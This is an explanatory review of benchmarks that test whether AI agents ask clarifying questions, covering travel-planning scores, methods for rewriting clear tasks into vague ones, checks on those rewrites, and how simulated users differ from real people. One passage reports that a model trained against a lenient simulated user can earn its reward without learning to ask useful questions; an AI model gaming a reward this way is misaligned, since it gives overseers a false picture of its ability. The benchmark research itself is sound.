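Two control versions of the test would help explain low scores. In one, the traveller could answer the same questions plainly, for example by saying "I want a direct flight" instead of complaining about long layovers. If scores rose, the hints were part of the problem. In the other, the agent could get all the preferences at the start. If it still chose badly, it had trouble with the options themselves, perhaps because it compared base fares and left out the cost of an upgrade. Qian and colleagues report neither version.

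Without these controls, the evidence doesn't fully support some of the paper's conclusions. Claude elicited more preferences than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a gap between understanding preferences and using them. Claude may instead have misread some of the hints. It also learned only about a third of the preferences, which would often leave it with several options that looked equally good.

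*InfoPO* comes closest to a controlled comparison. With reworded instructions that let the traveller be less subtle, one of its trained agents averaged 0.563 instead of 0.552. The change is small, but the average covers eight environments, only one of which is travel, so a larger effect on the travel scores could easily be hidden. The new instructions also changed more than the subtlety of the hints.

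### Later scores

Later papers report scores for more models on TravelGym, the training version of UserBench. The table compares scores for models not trained on TravelGym. The UserBench column shows the single-choice scores.

| Model | UserBench (July 2025) | UserRL (September 2025) | InfoPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.364 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 0.347 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.255 | – |
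| Qwen3-14B | 0.209 | 0.192 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 0.172 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.166 | 0.098 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.141 | 0.277 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.441 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 0.554 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 0.574 |

The scores in the last column are weak evidence that newer models are much better at the task. GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 in one paper and 0.596 in another, where it beat both GPT-4.1 and the much newer Gemini 3 Flash. Such a large difference for the same model must come mostly from how the researchers ran the test.

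One difference between the UserRL and InfoPO evaluations is the model that plays the traveller. UserRL uses GPT-4o at a temperature of 0, while InfoPO uses GPT-4o mini at 0.7. The choice of simulated user can change scores substantially. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent with different users on τ-bench, a test of retail and airline customer service. The agent succeeded in 64% of conversations with real users, in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user, and in just under 50% when two small pretrained models did.

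Even so, the simulated user may not explain the whole gap in the TravelGym scores. In InfoPO, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the user raised the trained agent's average across the eight environments only from 0.552 to 0.558. There may be other differences in the set-up or scoring that affect the travel task.

The UserRL scores are closer to the originals. The UserRL paper reports that models did substantially worse in TravelGym than in UserBench. This is true relative to UserBench's multi-choice scores, but GPT-4o and both Gemini models did better in TravelGym than on UserBench's single-choice measure. Models in TravelGym also had only 16 turns instead of 20, enough to ask about at most ten of the twelve preferences in a Travel-444 scenario.

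*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses TravelGym but changes the task further. Its simulated user takes on one of four personas and reveals only as much as a question requires. Depending on the setting, the agent can ask in words, send the user a form to fill in, or choose between the two. A form can cover several preferences at once, whereas UserBench's traveller reveals at most one per message, so scores from this version wouldn't be comparable with those in the table.

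*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints InfoPO's scores for untrained models instead of testing the models again, so it isn't independent evidence that those scores are right. The paper came out in October 2026, but the newest untrained model in its comparison is Gemini 3 Flash. Cai and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, to supervise the training of their agents, but they didn't test how well it could plan a trip.

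## How a clear task is made obscure, and how the rewrite is checked

UserBench's designers invented a goal, but other designers rewrite an existing task and keep its original wording as the hidden goal. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user answers from the original wording.

Removing details from a task tests how agents handle ambiguity only if they can do the original task. Otherwise, a failure on the rewrite may have nothing to do with the missing detail. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened tasks with three moderately capable models and kept a task only if at least two of them completed it with full information. *LHAW* (Pu and colleagues) was stricter with its software repair tasks, keeping only those that each of three reference models had solved at least once in three attempts.

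### One task, rewritten nine ways

In one LHAW task, the agent has to find a spreadsheet of respondent counts, copy its "unformatted" sheet to a "formatted" one, colour the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all the values horizontally. The first three rewrites in the table come from LHAW and change only the last two instructions. The others are invented examples of how other benchmarks' methods would change the same task.

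| Operation | What the agent is asked to do |
|---|---|
| None (the original) | Colour the header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all values horizontally. |
| Delete | Change the header cells' background colour and make sure all values "are in their cells". |
| Make vague | Use "a specific shade of blue" and centre the values. |
| Make generic | Use "an appropriate color" and align the values suitably. |
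| Remove the goal | I have a spreadsheet of respondent counts. Please process it. |
| Remove premises | Make a formatted copy of the sheet. |
| Use vague terms | Tidy the sheet up, with the top bit in sky blue and everything in the middle. |
| Generalise the details | Make a copy with coloured headers and aligned values. |
| Generalise the subject | Make my survey results look nicer. |
| Reword without removing anything | Make the headers grey, or no, sky blue (#87CEEB) after all, and centre all values horizontally. |

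LHAW's three versions look alike but give the agent different reasons to ask. "A specific shade of blue" strongly implies that the user has one in mind. "An appropriate color" seems to leave the choice to the agent, so an agent that picks pale green has followed the request but still fails the original test. The deleted version reads oddly because every value in a spreadsheet is already in its cell, so a person would suspect a missing word.

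Pu and colleagues compared the three operations on about 230 rewrites of office tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It failed all three attempts on 63% of the deleted versions, 65% of the generic ones and 76% of the vague ones, counting only failures that they attributed to missing information. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident assumption, while a deletion may let them notice the gap and ask. But the agent seems to have had no one to ask in these trials, so asking can't explain the difference. The published benchmark uses only deletion, of one or two details per task.

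To choose what to delete, a language model splits the request into short segments and labels each one. The label "goal" covers what the agent should produce, "constraint" covers rules and thresholds, "input" covers where the data is, and "context" covers background such as jargon or who "the team" is. The model then scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the value). These give a priority score:

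priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An output filename that the tests check for scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. An input filename scores 0.5, because an agent can probably find it by listing the folder's contents.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) applied the next three operations in the table to programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 problems in three ways, producing 2,250 versions. Removing the goal turns a request to add up the even numbers in a list into a request to "process" the list. Removing premises turns a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string into a request for any palindrome that uses the string. To make terms vague, GPT-4o keeps the logic but replaces technical words with everyday ones, so that "sort" becomes "organize".

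UserVille, a set of environments for training agents, replaces specific details with more general ones while keeping the overall intent. The result can be close to LHAW's generic versions, although a word such as "appropriate" suggests that the agent may choose, and a general word such as "coloured" doesn't.

### Working backwards from what the user wants

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, which tests agents that operate phone apps, start with a list of requirements and derive the requests from it. They define the gap between the user's true intent and the instruction that the agent sees as

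G = U ∖ S

where U is the set of everything the user wants and S is the set of requirements stated in the instruction. G is what remains when S is taken away from U. If G is empty, the agent has no need to ask.

In the paper's example, U contains three requirements for a McDonald's order: a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The meal is the anchor, the requirement that determines the kind of task. The drink is an explicit constraint, because the app makes the customer choose one. Having no ice is an implicit preference. The app hides the ice option in a submenu and gives it a default setting.

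Sun and colleagues then write instructions at up to four levels of clarity. A "detailed" instruction lists the requirements and the steps in the app, and a "standard" one lists only the requirements. An "incomplete" instruction keeps the anchor but drops one or more of the other requirements, as in "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." An "ambiguous" one replaces the anchor with something broader, in this case a hamburger meal. Few English speakers would call a Filet-O-Fish a hamburger, so this rewrite is slightly misleading as well as ambiguous. Of the 240 tasks, 108 require interaction with the user, and the other 132 can serve as clear controls.

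An agent could fill many incomplete orders correctly by accepting the app's defaults. To prevent this, AmbiBench sets every detail that an instruction might omit to something other than the default. If the app would add an ordinary Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This removes one source of lucky successes, but it also makes an omitted detail more likely to cause a mistake than it is in ordinary use, where people often leave out a detail because the default suits them.

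### Rewording without removing anything

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a framework since renamed TAI3, mostly searches for wordings that confuse an agent even though nothing is missing from the request. It starts from an API, the fixed set of commands and parameters through which software controls a service. In one example, a command gives a guest access through a smart lock, and its parameters include a start time and an end time. For each parameter, a language model lists kinds of valid, invalid and missing values and writes a plain request for each kind.

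A second step changes the wording. If u is the plain request and u′ the changed one, the framework looks for cases where

I(u′) = I(u) but π(u′) ≠ π(u)

Here, I is the user's intent and π is the series of commands the agent carries out. So the intent stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes. One strategy is to have the user hesitate between two options, as in the last row of the table above. Another is to split an amount of money across two sentences so the agent has to add up the parts.

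The correct response depends on the request the framework started from. If the user asks for access for a guest "tomorrow" without giving hours, the agent should ask for them. In the published example, the agent instead granted access for the whole day. If the user only hesitates before giving a clear answer, the agent doesn't need to ask.

A language model checks that each new wording keeps the original intent. Running the agent on every wording that passes would be slow, so a small model first estimates which ones are likely to cause errors. It does this by calculating how probable the original intent is, given the new wording:

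score = Σ log P(tᵢ | u′, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The symbols t₁, t₂ and so on stand for the pieces of text that spell out the intent. A low score means the small model could hardly have inferred the intent from u′, and low-scoring wordings go to the agent first.

This makes the search efficient, but it also favours the wordings most likely to have lost the intent. An awkward request and one that no longer makes sense can both score low, so the benchmark relies on the earlier check to tell them apart. Because the framework is designed to find requests that cause errors, its error rate can't be used as an estimate of the rate for ordinary requests.

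### Four families of fault

These operations came from particular kinds of task. Bao and colleagues instead based the four families of fault in their benchmark, Drift-Bench, on theories of communication, chiefly the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people expect from each other in conversation. The examples below are invented.

| Family | What is wrong with the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
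| Intention | The agent can't recover the goal from the words. | "That sheet looks dreadful, and the meeting's tomorrow." |
| Premise | The request assumes something false or impossible. | "Keep the blue headers from the formatted sheet," when there is no such sheet yet. |
| Parameter | A value that the agent needs is missing or buried among distracting details. | "Give the headers a background colour." |
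| Expression | The wording is vague or has several readings. | "Make the top the usual blue." |

Each family roughly matches one of Grice's expectations, which are that a remark is relevant, true, sufficiently informative and clear. For premise faults, Bao and colleagues also draw on J. L. Austin's theory that an utterance can perform an action only under the right conditions; for example, nobody can cancel an order that doesn't exist. They single out this family as a safety problem because an agent that acts on a false premise may do something it can't undo.

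In Drift-Bench's scheme, LHAW's deletions are mostly parameter faults, though removing the deliverable can also hide the intention. ClarEval's "missing premises" are parameter faults too, because they are constraints the user left out. A premise fault in Drift-Bench is a false statement by the user. An agent can ask for a missing parameter, such as a sort order, but it has to contradict a user who is mistaken.

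To create the faults, Bao and colleagues have language models extract the action, parameters and expected output from a clear task, choose how to alter them, and write the new request. Some faults change the user's stated goal or replace one value with another, which is more drastic than leaving something out.

### Why a rewrite needs checking

A poor score on rewritten tasks is hard to interpret if nobody has checked the rewrites. Sometimes a rewrite removes nothing the agent needs. In one LHAW example, the original task is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The rewrite deletes the instruction to calculate earnings but still asks for a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". LHAW expects the agent to ask what calculation to perform, but an agent that reads the column headings has little reason to ask.

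A rewrite can also produce a different task that is clear. In an example from Pu and colleagues, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. An agent that returns everyone has done what the user asked, and it had no reason to ask about age limits. The test marks the result wrong only because it still checks for the original task.

At the other extreme, a rewrite may be impossible to decode. ClarEval's instructions to GPT-4o suggest replacing "prime number" with "special number", from which no reader could recover the original term. This does no harm if the agent can ask what makes a number special, but if it has no user to ask, the test would only measure luck.

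Li and colleagues had three senior software engineers check whether the rewrites were unsolvable without assumptions, whether they sounded plausible, and whether the simulated user's answers matched the original. About 12% needed revision or removal. Even so, one of the paper's examples is doubtful. The original task is to sort a list of dictionaries by their "id" key, which the rewrite changes to "organize" the list. Li and colleagues credit GPT-5-Coder for asking whether the order should be ascending or descending, and count it as a failure when CodeLlama-70B sorts in ascending order without asking. But the original, as printed, doesn't specify an order either. Ascending is the usual default, so CodeLlama's code would probably have been correct.

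Another check is to run a model on both versions of each task. GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified programming tasks, but only 9% of the rewritten ones when it wrote code without asking. This drop shows that the rewrites removed a lot of information overall, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. GPT-4o still solved about 10% of the tasks whose goal was meant to be removed. Those rewrites may have left clues, or GPT-4o may have recognised the problems, which come from a well-known collection called HumanEval.

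Li and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that vague terms are the hardest type, because GPT-4o solved only 6.7% of those tasks, compared with 9.8% and 10.4% for the other two types. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these percentages correspond to 11, 16 and 17 solved, and a difference of five or six problems is weak evidence for a ranking.

### LHAW's check: run agents on each rewrite

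Pu and colleagues apply the same idea to each rewrite separately. They run an agent on the rewrite three times and record which of the task's checkpoints the agent passes each time. They then classify the rewrite by how many runs succeed and whether the runs pass the same checkpoints.

| Class | Successful attempts | End states | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Same or different | The agent needs the missing detail. |
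| Divergent | At least one | Different | The agent sometimes guesses correctly. |
| Benign | At least one | All the same | The agent reliably infers the detail. |
| New task | None | All the same | The agent has completed a different task. |

A rewrite with no successes and identical end states fits both the first row and the last. Gemini 3 Flash then judges whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the request as written. If both are true, Pu and colleagues discard the rewrite as a new task. They would discard the request for all users at this step.

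For the office tasks, deletion produced 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The researchers then sampled from the first three classes to get the mixture they wanted. The final benchmark contains 285 rewrites:

| Source of the tasks | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 31 | 34 | 35 |
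| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 50 | 30 | 20 |

When agents had no user to ask, the average success rate across models fell from 96% to 44% on MCP-Atlas, but only from 91% to 73% on SWE-Bench Pro. The drops differ partly because the designers made half of the MCP-Atlas rewrites outcome-critical, but fewer than a third of those from the other benchmarks.

Sorting rewrites by outcome has an advantage over asking a language model whether a request seems vague. If the agent can find the missing file by looking in the folder, it will succeed, and the rewrite will count as benign however incomplete it looks. Pu and colleagues write of "explicit guarantees" about how missing information affects agents, but that phrase is too strong for several reasons.

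The most basic problem is that three attempts are too few. An agent that guesses correctly one time in five has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of failing all three. The agent could therefore occasionally succeed on many of the rewrites classed as outcome-critical.

The office-task results suggest that the classes are unstable. Gemini 3 Flash's attempts determined the classes for those tasks, so by definition it had succeeded at least once on every divergent rewrite. When Pu and colleagues later tested the same model on the benchmark's 30 divergent rewrites, again with three attempts and no user, it succeeded at least once on only 36% of them.

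The office tasks are also hard even when nothing is left out. Too few agents completed them for the strict selection used elsewhere, so Pu and colleagues accepted 13 tasks on which the reference models passed at least half of the checkpoints on average. Four of these had never been fully completed by any reference model. An agent will probably fail every rewrite of such a task, whatever detail is missing, and the sorting procedure will then label that detail outcome-critical. On the complete versions of the tasks whose rewrites received this label, the five models succeeded only 45% to 63% of the time. The equivalent figures on MCP-Atlas were at least 87%, so the label is more trustworthy there.

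### Critical for which agent?

The labels also depend on which models made the attempts. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Pro rewrites that each of four models solved at least once in three attempts, with no user to ask.

| Model | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 82% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 88% | 100% |

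Claude solved nearly half of the "outcome-critical" tasks, which an agent supposedly can't solve without asking. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on these tasks and 100% on the other two classes. Any agent whose own attempts decided the classes must get these scores, because of how LHAW defines them. LHAW therefore almost certainly sorted the tasks by GPT-5.2's attempts, so "outcome-critical" here means critical for GPT-5.2.

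This complicates the comparison between models. With a user available, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71% on the outcome-critical rewrites, while Claude rose only from 45% to 48%. Much of GPT-5.2's gain is probably real, because it asked questions in 81% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Claude's 11%. But it started from zero because the researchers had selected the tasks that it failed. If it had tried them again without asking, it would probably have solved a few, and its gain would look smaller.

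The models agree more closely on MCP-Atlas, where all five solved between 6% and 14% of the outcome-critical rewrites without asking. When several agents from different companies fail on the same rewrites and succeed on the originals, the missing detail is the obvious explanation. Using several agents to sort the rewrites from the start would make the label less dependent on any one of them. The sorting would still need repeating as models improve, since a later model may find in a folder or a codebase what an earlier one missed.

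The filter for new tasks has a gap too. Suppose an agent is asked to "change the background color of top-header cells" and chooses green on the first attempt and grey on the second. Both choices satisfy the request as written but fail the original test. Because the attempts produced different answers, the judge should not classify this as a new task, so it stays in the benchmark as outcome-critical. But no number of attempts can show whether the user needed sky blue or would have been happy with any colour.

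### Drift-Bench++'s check: recover the edit and run both versions

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) check the rewrite without using an agent's success or failure. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, applies Drift-Bench's four families of fault, which divide into 11 types, to WebShop, a simulated online shop, and to the retail and airline versions of τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents. They point out that telling a language model to put a certain fault in a request doesn't guarantee that the fault will be there.

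Each original task becomes a structured intent, I₀, which consists of the type of task and a set of conditions. For example, one WebShop shopper wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20. A language model uses these conditions and a type of fault to write the request that the agent will see. The request is then checked in three steps.

**Two judges recover the edit.** Two language models each read the request alongside the true intent and describe what has changed, such as "the price limit is missing". If E₁ and E₂ are the two judges, Q is the request and δ is the edit, the rule is

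δ = E₁(Q, I₀) = E₂(Q, I₀)

The two judges can use different words, but they must identify the same kind of fault in the same conditions. The request fails if either judge finds that it states a value that was supposed to be hidden.

**A program checks the wording.** The text must include every value that should remain and none that should be hidden. Some faults have special rules. For example, when the task is buried in irrelevant chatter, the off-topic passage must be at least 25 words long and no shorter than the request itself.

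**The program runs both intents.** It applies the edit to the true intent to get I₁, the intent that the request expresses if taken literally. The benchmark's own software, O, then finds the correct results for both:

I₁ = Apply(I₀, δ)

Y₀ = O(I₀), Y₁ = O(I₁)

In WebShop, Y₀ is the set of purchases that would satisfy the shopper, and Y₁ is the set that would satisfy the request as written. The fault determines how the two sets should differ.

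| Fault | Required result | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value or a false assumption | Y₁ ≠ Y₀ | Different purchases qualify. |
| An extra requirement | Y₁ ⊊ Y₀ | Fewer purchases qualify, perhaps none. |
| A requirement withheld or left vague | Y₁ ⊋ Y₀ | All the original purchases qualify, and so do others. |
| An ambiguous phrase | Two readings give different results, one of them Y₀ | The choice of reading matters. |
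| Irrelevant text or oblique phrasing | Y₁ = Y₀ | The same purchases qualify. |

(Some tasks have a single correct result instead of a set. For these, a withheld requirement only has to change the result.)

Withholding a requirement should change the outcome, because otherwise the agent has nothing to gain by asking about it. If the request is only phrased indirectly, the outcome should stay the same, because the user has still expressed everything they want. A different outcome would mean that the rewrite had altered the goal.

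For the jeans, one rewrite replaces the $20 limit with "options that fit my budget". Both judges mark the price as missing, and the program confirms that the figure is gone and the other conditions remain. In the shop, 14 purchases meet all the conditions, and 25 do when the price limit is removed, so the rewrite passes.

The verifier rejected 31% of the requests written for WebShop, 47% of those for the retail tasks and 48% of those for the airline tasks. Some of the rejected requests may have been usable, since the rules are strict, but the figures are a good reason to distrust benchmarks that use a language model's rewrites without checking them.

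### What the Drift-Bench++ check misses

Both judges see the true intent, so their agreement shows that someone who knows the answer can tell what the rewrite changed. It does not show that an agent could work out the intent or would know what to ask. The judges are less independent than two outside reviewers would be, because one of them, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, also writes the requests.

The problem is clearest when the rewrite contains a wrong value. Suppose the shopper wants black jeans but the request says grey. This rewrite could pass the check, because Zhang and colleagues require only that a wrong value change the answer, not that it make the task impossible. Yet if the shop has suitable grey jeans, nothing in the request or the shop would make the agent suspicious. The agent could discover the mistake by confirming every detail before it buys anything, but most benchmarks discourage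 that sort of questioning.

The change in outcome can also be small. An agent that never asks about the budget and picks at random from the 25 matching purchases has a 14 in 25 chance (56%) of satisfying the shopper. It would fail three times in a row only about 9% of the time, so LHAW's procedure would probably classify this rewrite as divergent. Drift-Bench++ records the sizes of both sets, so researchers can at least distinguish a missing detail that nearly always matters from one that matters half the time.

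For oblique phrasing, running both intents adds almost nothing, because if the judges agree that the request changes none of the conditions, I₁ is the same as I₀ and the results must match. The check therefore depends on the judges and the wording rules. Those rules also require every true value to appear in the text, so an oblique request here is much easier to decode than the hints in UserBench, where the traveller tries not to name the preference at all.

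The set rule can also reject a sensible rewrite. If the request for jeans leaves out the size, the shop's software still finds 14 qualifying purchases, but not the same 14. The rewrite would therefore seem to fail the test for a withheld requirement, under which all the original purchases must still qualify, even though the size matters to the shopper.

Finally, the method requires tasks that a program can break into conditions and then solve from those conditions, such as shopping and airline bookings. It would be much harder to apply to LHAW's job descriptions and spreadsheets, because no software can list every acceptable result. The only practical check there may be to run an agent and look at what it produces.

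## The simulated user and how it differs from real users

What an agent can learn depends on the simulated user that answers its questions, even when researchers have checked the request carefully. The designers decide what this user knows, which questions it answers, whether it volunteers information and how many questions it accepts. Two benchmarks with the same request and hidden goal could therefore give the same agent very different scores.

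### Which questions get an answer

The simulated user is most generous in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification. It answers any question with everything the designers removed from the task. This is reasonable in a study of timing, but it means a vague question works as well as a precise one.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests question answering over several turns, has one of the strictest rules. Its simulated user has a reference question that the agent should ask and a prepared answer to it. If the agent's question means roughly the same thing, the user gives that answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant", even to a sensible question that the designers hadn't thought of.

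Other benchmarks are in between. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user receives the intended meaning of the original question and some background, and answers any clarifying question that this material covers. *ABISS* (2026), which tests systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, has several models vote on whether each clarifying question is relevant, technical or irrelevant. The simulated user answers relevant questions from the hidden knowledge and technical ones, such as how to order the results, from parts of the correct query. A vote should be more reliable than the single model that sorts messages in UserBench.

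Suppose a shopper asks for black wide-leg jeans but leaves out the size (3X-Large) and the price limit ($20). The table shows how an agent would fare with two different questions. The replies are invented to fit each rule.

| Rule | "Is there anything else I should know?" | "What size do you need, and what's your budget?" |
|---|---|---|
| Any question releases everything | "3X-Large, and under $20." | "3X-Large, and under $20." |
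| A question releases every detail it matches, as in VagueBench | "You decide for me." | "3X-Large, and under $20." |
| A specific question releases one detail, as in UserBench | "Could you be more specific?" | A hint about the size or the budget |
| A specific question releases what it asks for, and a broad one gets a plain no | "No, that's all." | "3X-Large, and under $20." |

The simulated user answers the broad question fully under the first rule and reveals nothing under the others. The unhelpful reply "Could you be more specific?" suggests there is more to find out, so the agent may try again. But "No, that's all" is false, and an agent that believes it will stop asking and probably buy the wrong jeans.

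Designers have a good reason to make simulated users strict about what they reveal. If asking "anything else?" got the user to reveal the whole hidden goal, an agent could do well without working out what was missing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask clarifying questions on τ-bench, the customer service test. They argue that when a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to generic questions, the model can earn its reward without learning to ask useful ones, so they replaced τ-bench's relaxed user with a strict one during training.

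The drawback of a strict rule is that it gives the agent no credit for broad questions, which real people often answer. If a travel agent asks about hotel preferences, a traveller might well mention parking and breakfast in one reply.

The simulated user's knowledge also matters. UserBench's traveller can't make up new preferences. The model that plays the user in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for users with different personas, improvises more. About 78% of its answers add details that are not in the task, and 9% conflict with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29.

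In one of these tasks, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent passed when it didn't ask. It therefore scored worse for asking a reasonable question, because the simulated user gave a bad answer.

### Patience and decision styles

UserBench limits the number of turns, but its traveller never gets tired of questions. In Drift-Bench++, Zhang and colleagues give the user a patience budget, normally 10 points. If b is the remaining budget and c(a) is the cost of the agent's latest action, the budget changes as follows:

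b(new) = b(old) − c(a)

The agent loses 2 patience points for asking a question, 4 for making a proposal that the user rejects, and 1 for sending a badly formatted message. Searching the shop uses no points because it doesn't bother the user. The agent could ask five questions, or ask three and have one proposal rejected. Once it runs out of points, or wants to ask a question but has too few left, it has to submit its best answer. That answer can still earn full marks, so the points limit how much the agent can ask but don't directly affect its score.

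The budget also depends on the user's persona. Zhang and colleagues adapted five decision-making styles from a psychological framework by Susanne Scott and Reginald Bruce and gave each style its own settings.

| Persona | Patience | Details per answer | Refuses to answer | Volunteers another detail | Hints at what is wrong with a rejected proposal | Reconsiders when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
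| Rational | 10 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Dependent | 12 | 2 | 0% | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Avoidant | 8 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Intuitive | 9 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Spontaneous | 7 | 1 | 5% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

These settings greatly affect how much an agent can learn. With a dependent user, an agent can ask six questions and learn up to twelve details, not counting any the user volunteers. With an avoidant user, it can ask only four questions, and the user may refuse half of them. The user must answer if the agent asks about the same requirement twice in a row. If the user refuses the first question about each requirement and the agent asks again, the agent would learn just two details.

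A state machine makes all these decisions. It is an ordinary program that tracks the user's current goal, the details already revealed and the remaining patience. The language model only matches the agent's question to a requirement, without seeing the hidden values, and puts into words whatever the program releases. While matching a question about price, for example, it can't reveal the $20 limit because it doesn't have that number yet.

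A separate check confirms that the reply contains the released detail before the agent gets credit for learning it. If the agent asks three questions in a row that match no requirement, the simulated user helps by volunteering one, much as UserBench's traveller does.

Unlike UserBench's traveller, this user can change their mind. A question about colour might prompt the shopper to switch from black jeans to grey. The shopper doesn't announce the change, but later answers and the final check follow the new goal. Other changes become possible as the user's patience runs down. The program caps the number of changes in each conversation, however many questions the agent asks.

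Zhang and colleagues also tested whether judges could identify the persona from the user's messages alone. The judges did so well over 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance, which shows that the five personas behave differently. The result isn't evidence that avoidant people refuse half of all questions, and the paper describes the settings as conditions for a stress test, not estimates of how people behave.

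*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraitBasis, a method for varying simulated users' traits, such as impatience or incoherence. It finds directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to these traits and uses them to adjust how strongly the simulated user shows each one. When τ-bench's simulated users had such traits, frontier models' performance fell by 4% to 20% on average. An agent that does well with a calm, clear user may therefore do noticeably worse with a difficult one, although the result doesn't show how many real users are like that.

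### Simulators compared with people

Researchers can test a simulator's realism by replacing it with people and leaving everything else the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. It compares 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customer, using GPT-5.2 as the agent.

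The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode". Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person may just say that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the rest.

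The simulators also wrote differently from people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. This might make a test harder in places, but it differs from the uncertainty of a user who doesn't know what they want.

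By contrast, four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour led to lower agent success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

A summary score from 0 to 100 averages six measures of similarity to real users, covering behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

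*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that simulators don't always make tasks easier. The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then chose 18 tasks for a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with a simulated user, and the researchers picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. Each participant completed four tasks. To measure how far the simulation was from the results with people, the researchers calculated

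gap = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

For participants in the United States, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages were much closer because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The tasks were chosen so that the simulated success rates averaged 50%, and the agent averaged 45.2% with these participants. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

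How the researchers chose the tasks may explain some of the gap on the hardest ones. As with LHAW's three attempts, five failures don't rule out an occasional success, so new simulated runs of the "0%" tasks would probably have produced a few successes. This doesn't explain the 39% result, because the success rate on new runs of the "60%" tasks would be more likely to rise towards the 68% average for all retail tasks. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

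The agent's success also depended on who was using it. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

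The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A benchmark with one standard simulated user could therefore give an agent a good overall score even if the agent works badly for some people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation was less accurate for people in India, Kenya and Nigeria than for speakers of Standard American English, but differences between countries in the agent's success rate were not statistically significant.

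In both studies, the customers had a full description of what they wanted. Ask2Decide, described in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), is closer to tests such as UserBench because the agent has to ask for missing facts. The agent plans vehicle routes, staff schedules and the like from incomplete records, while an operator has notes about what has changed that day, for example that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

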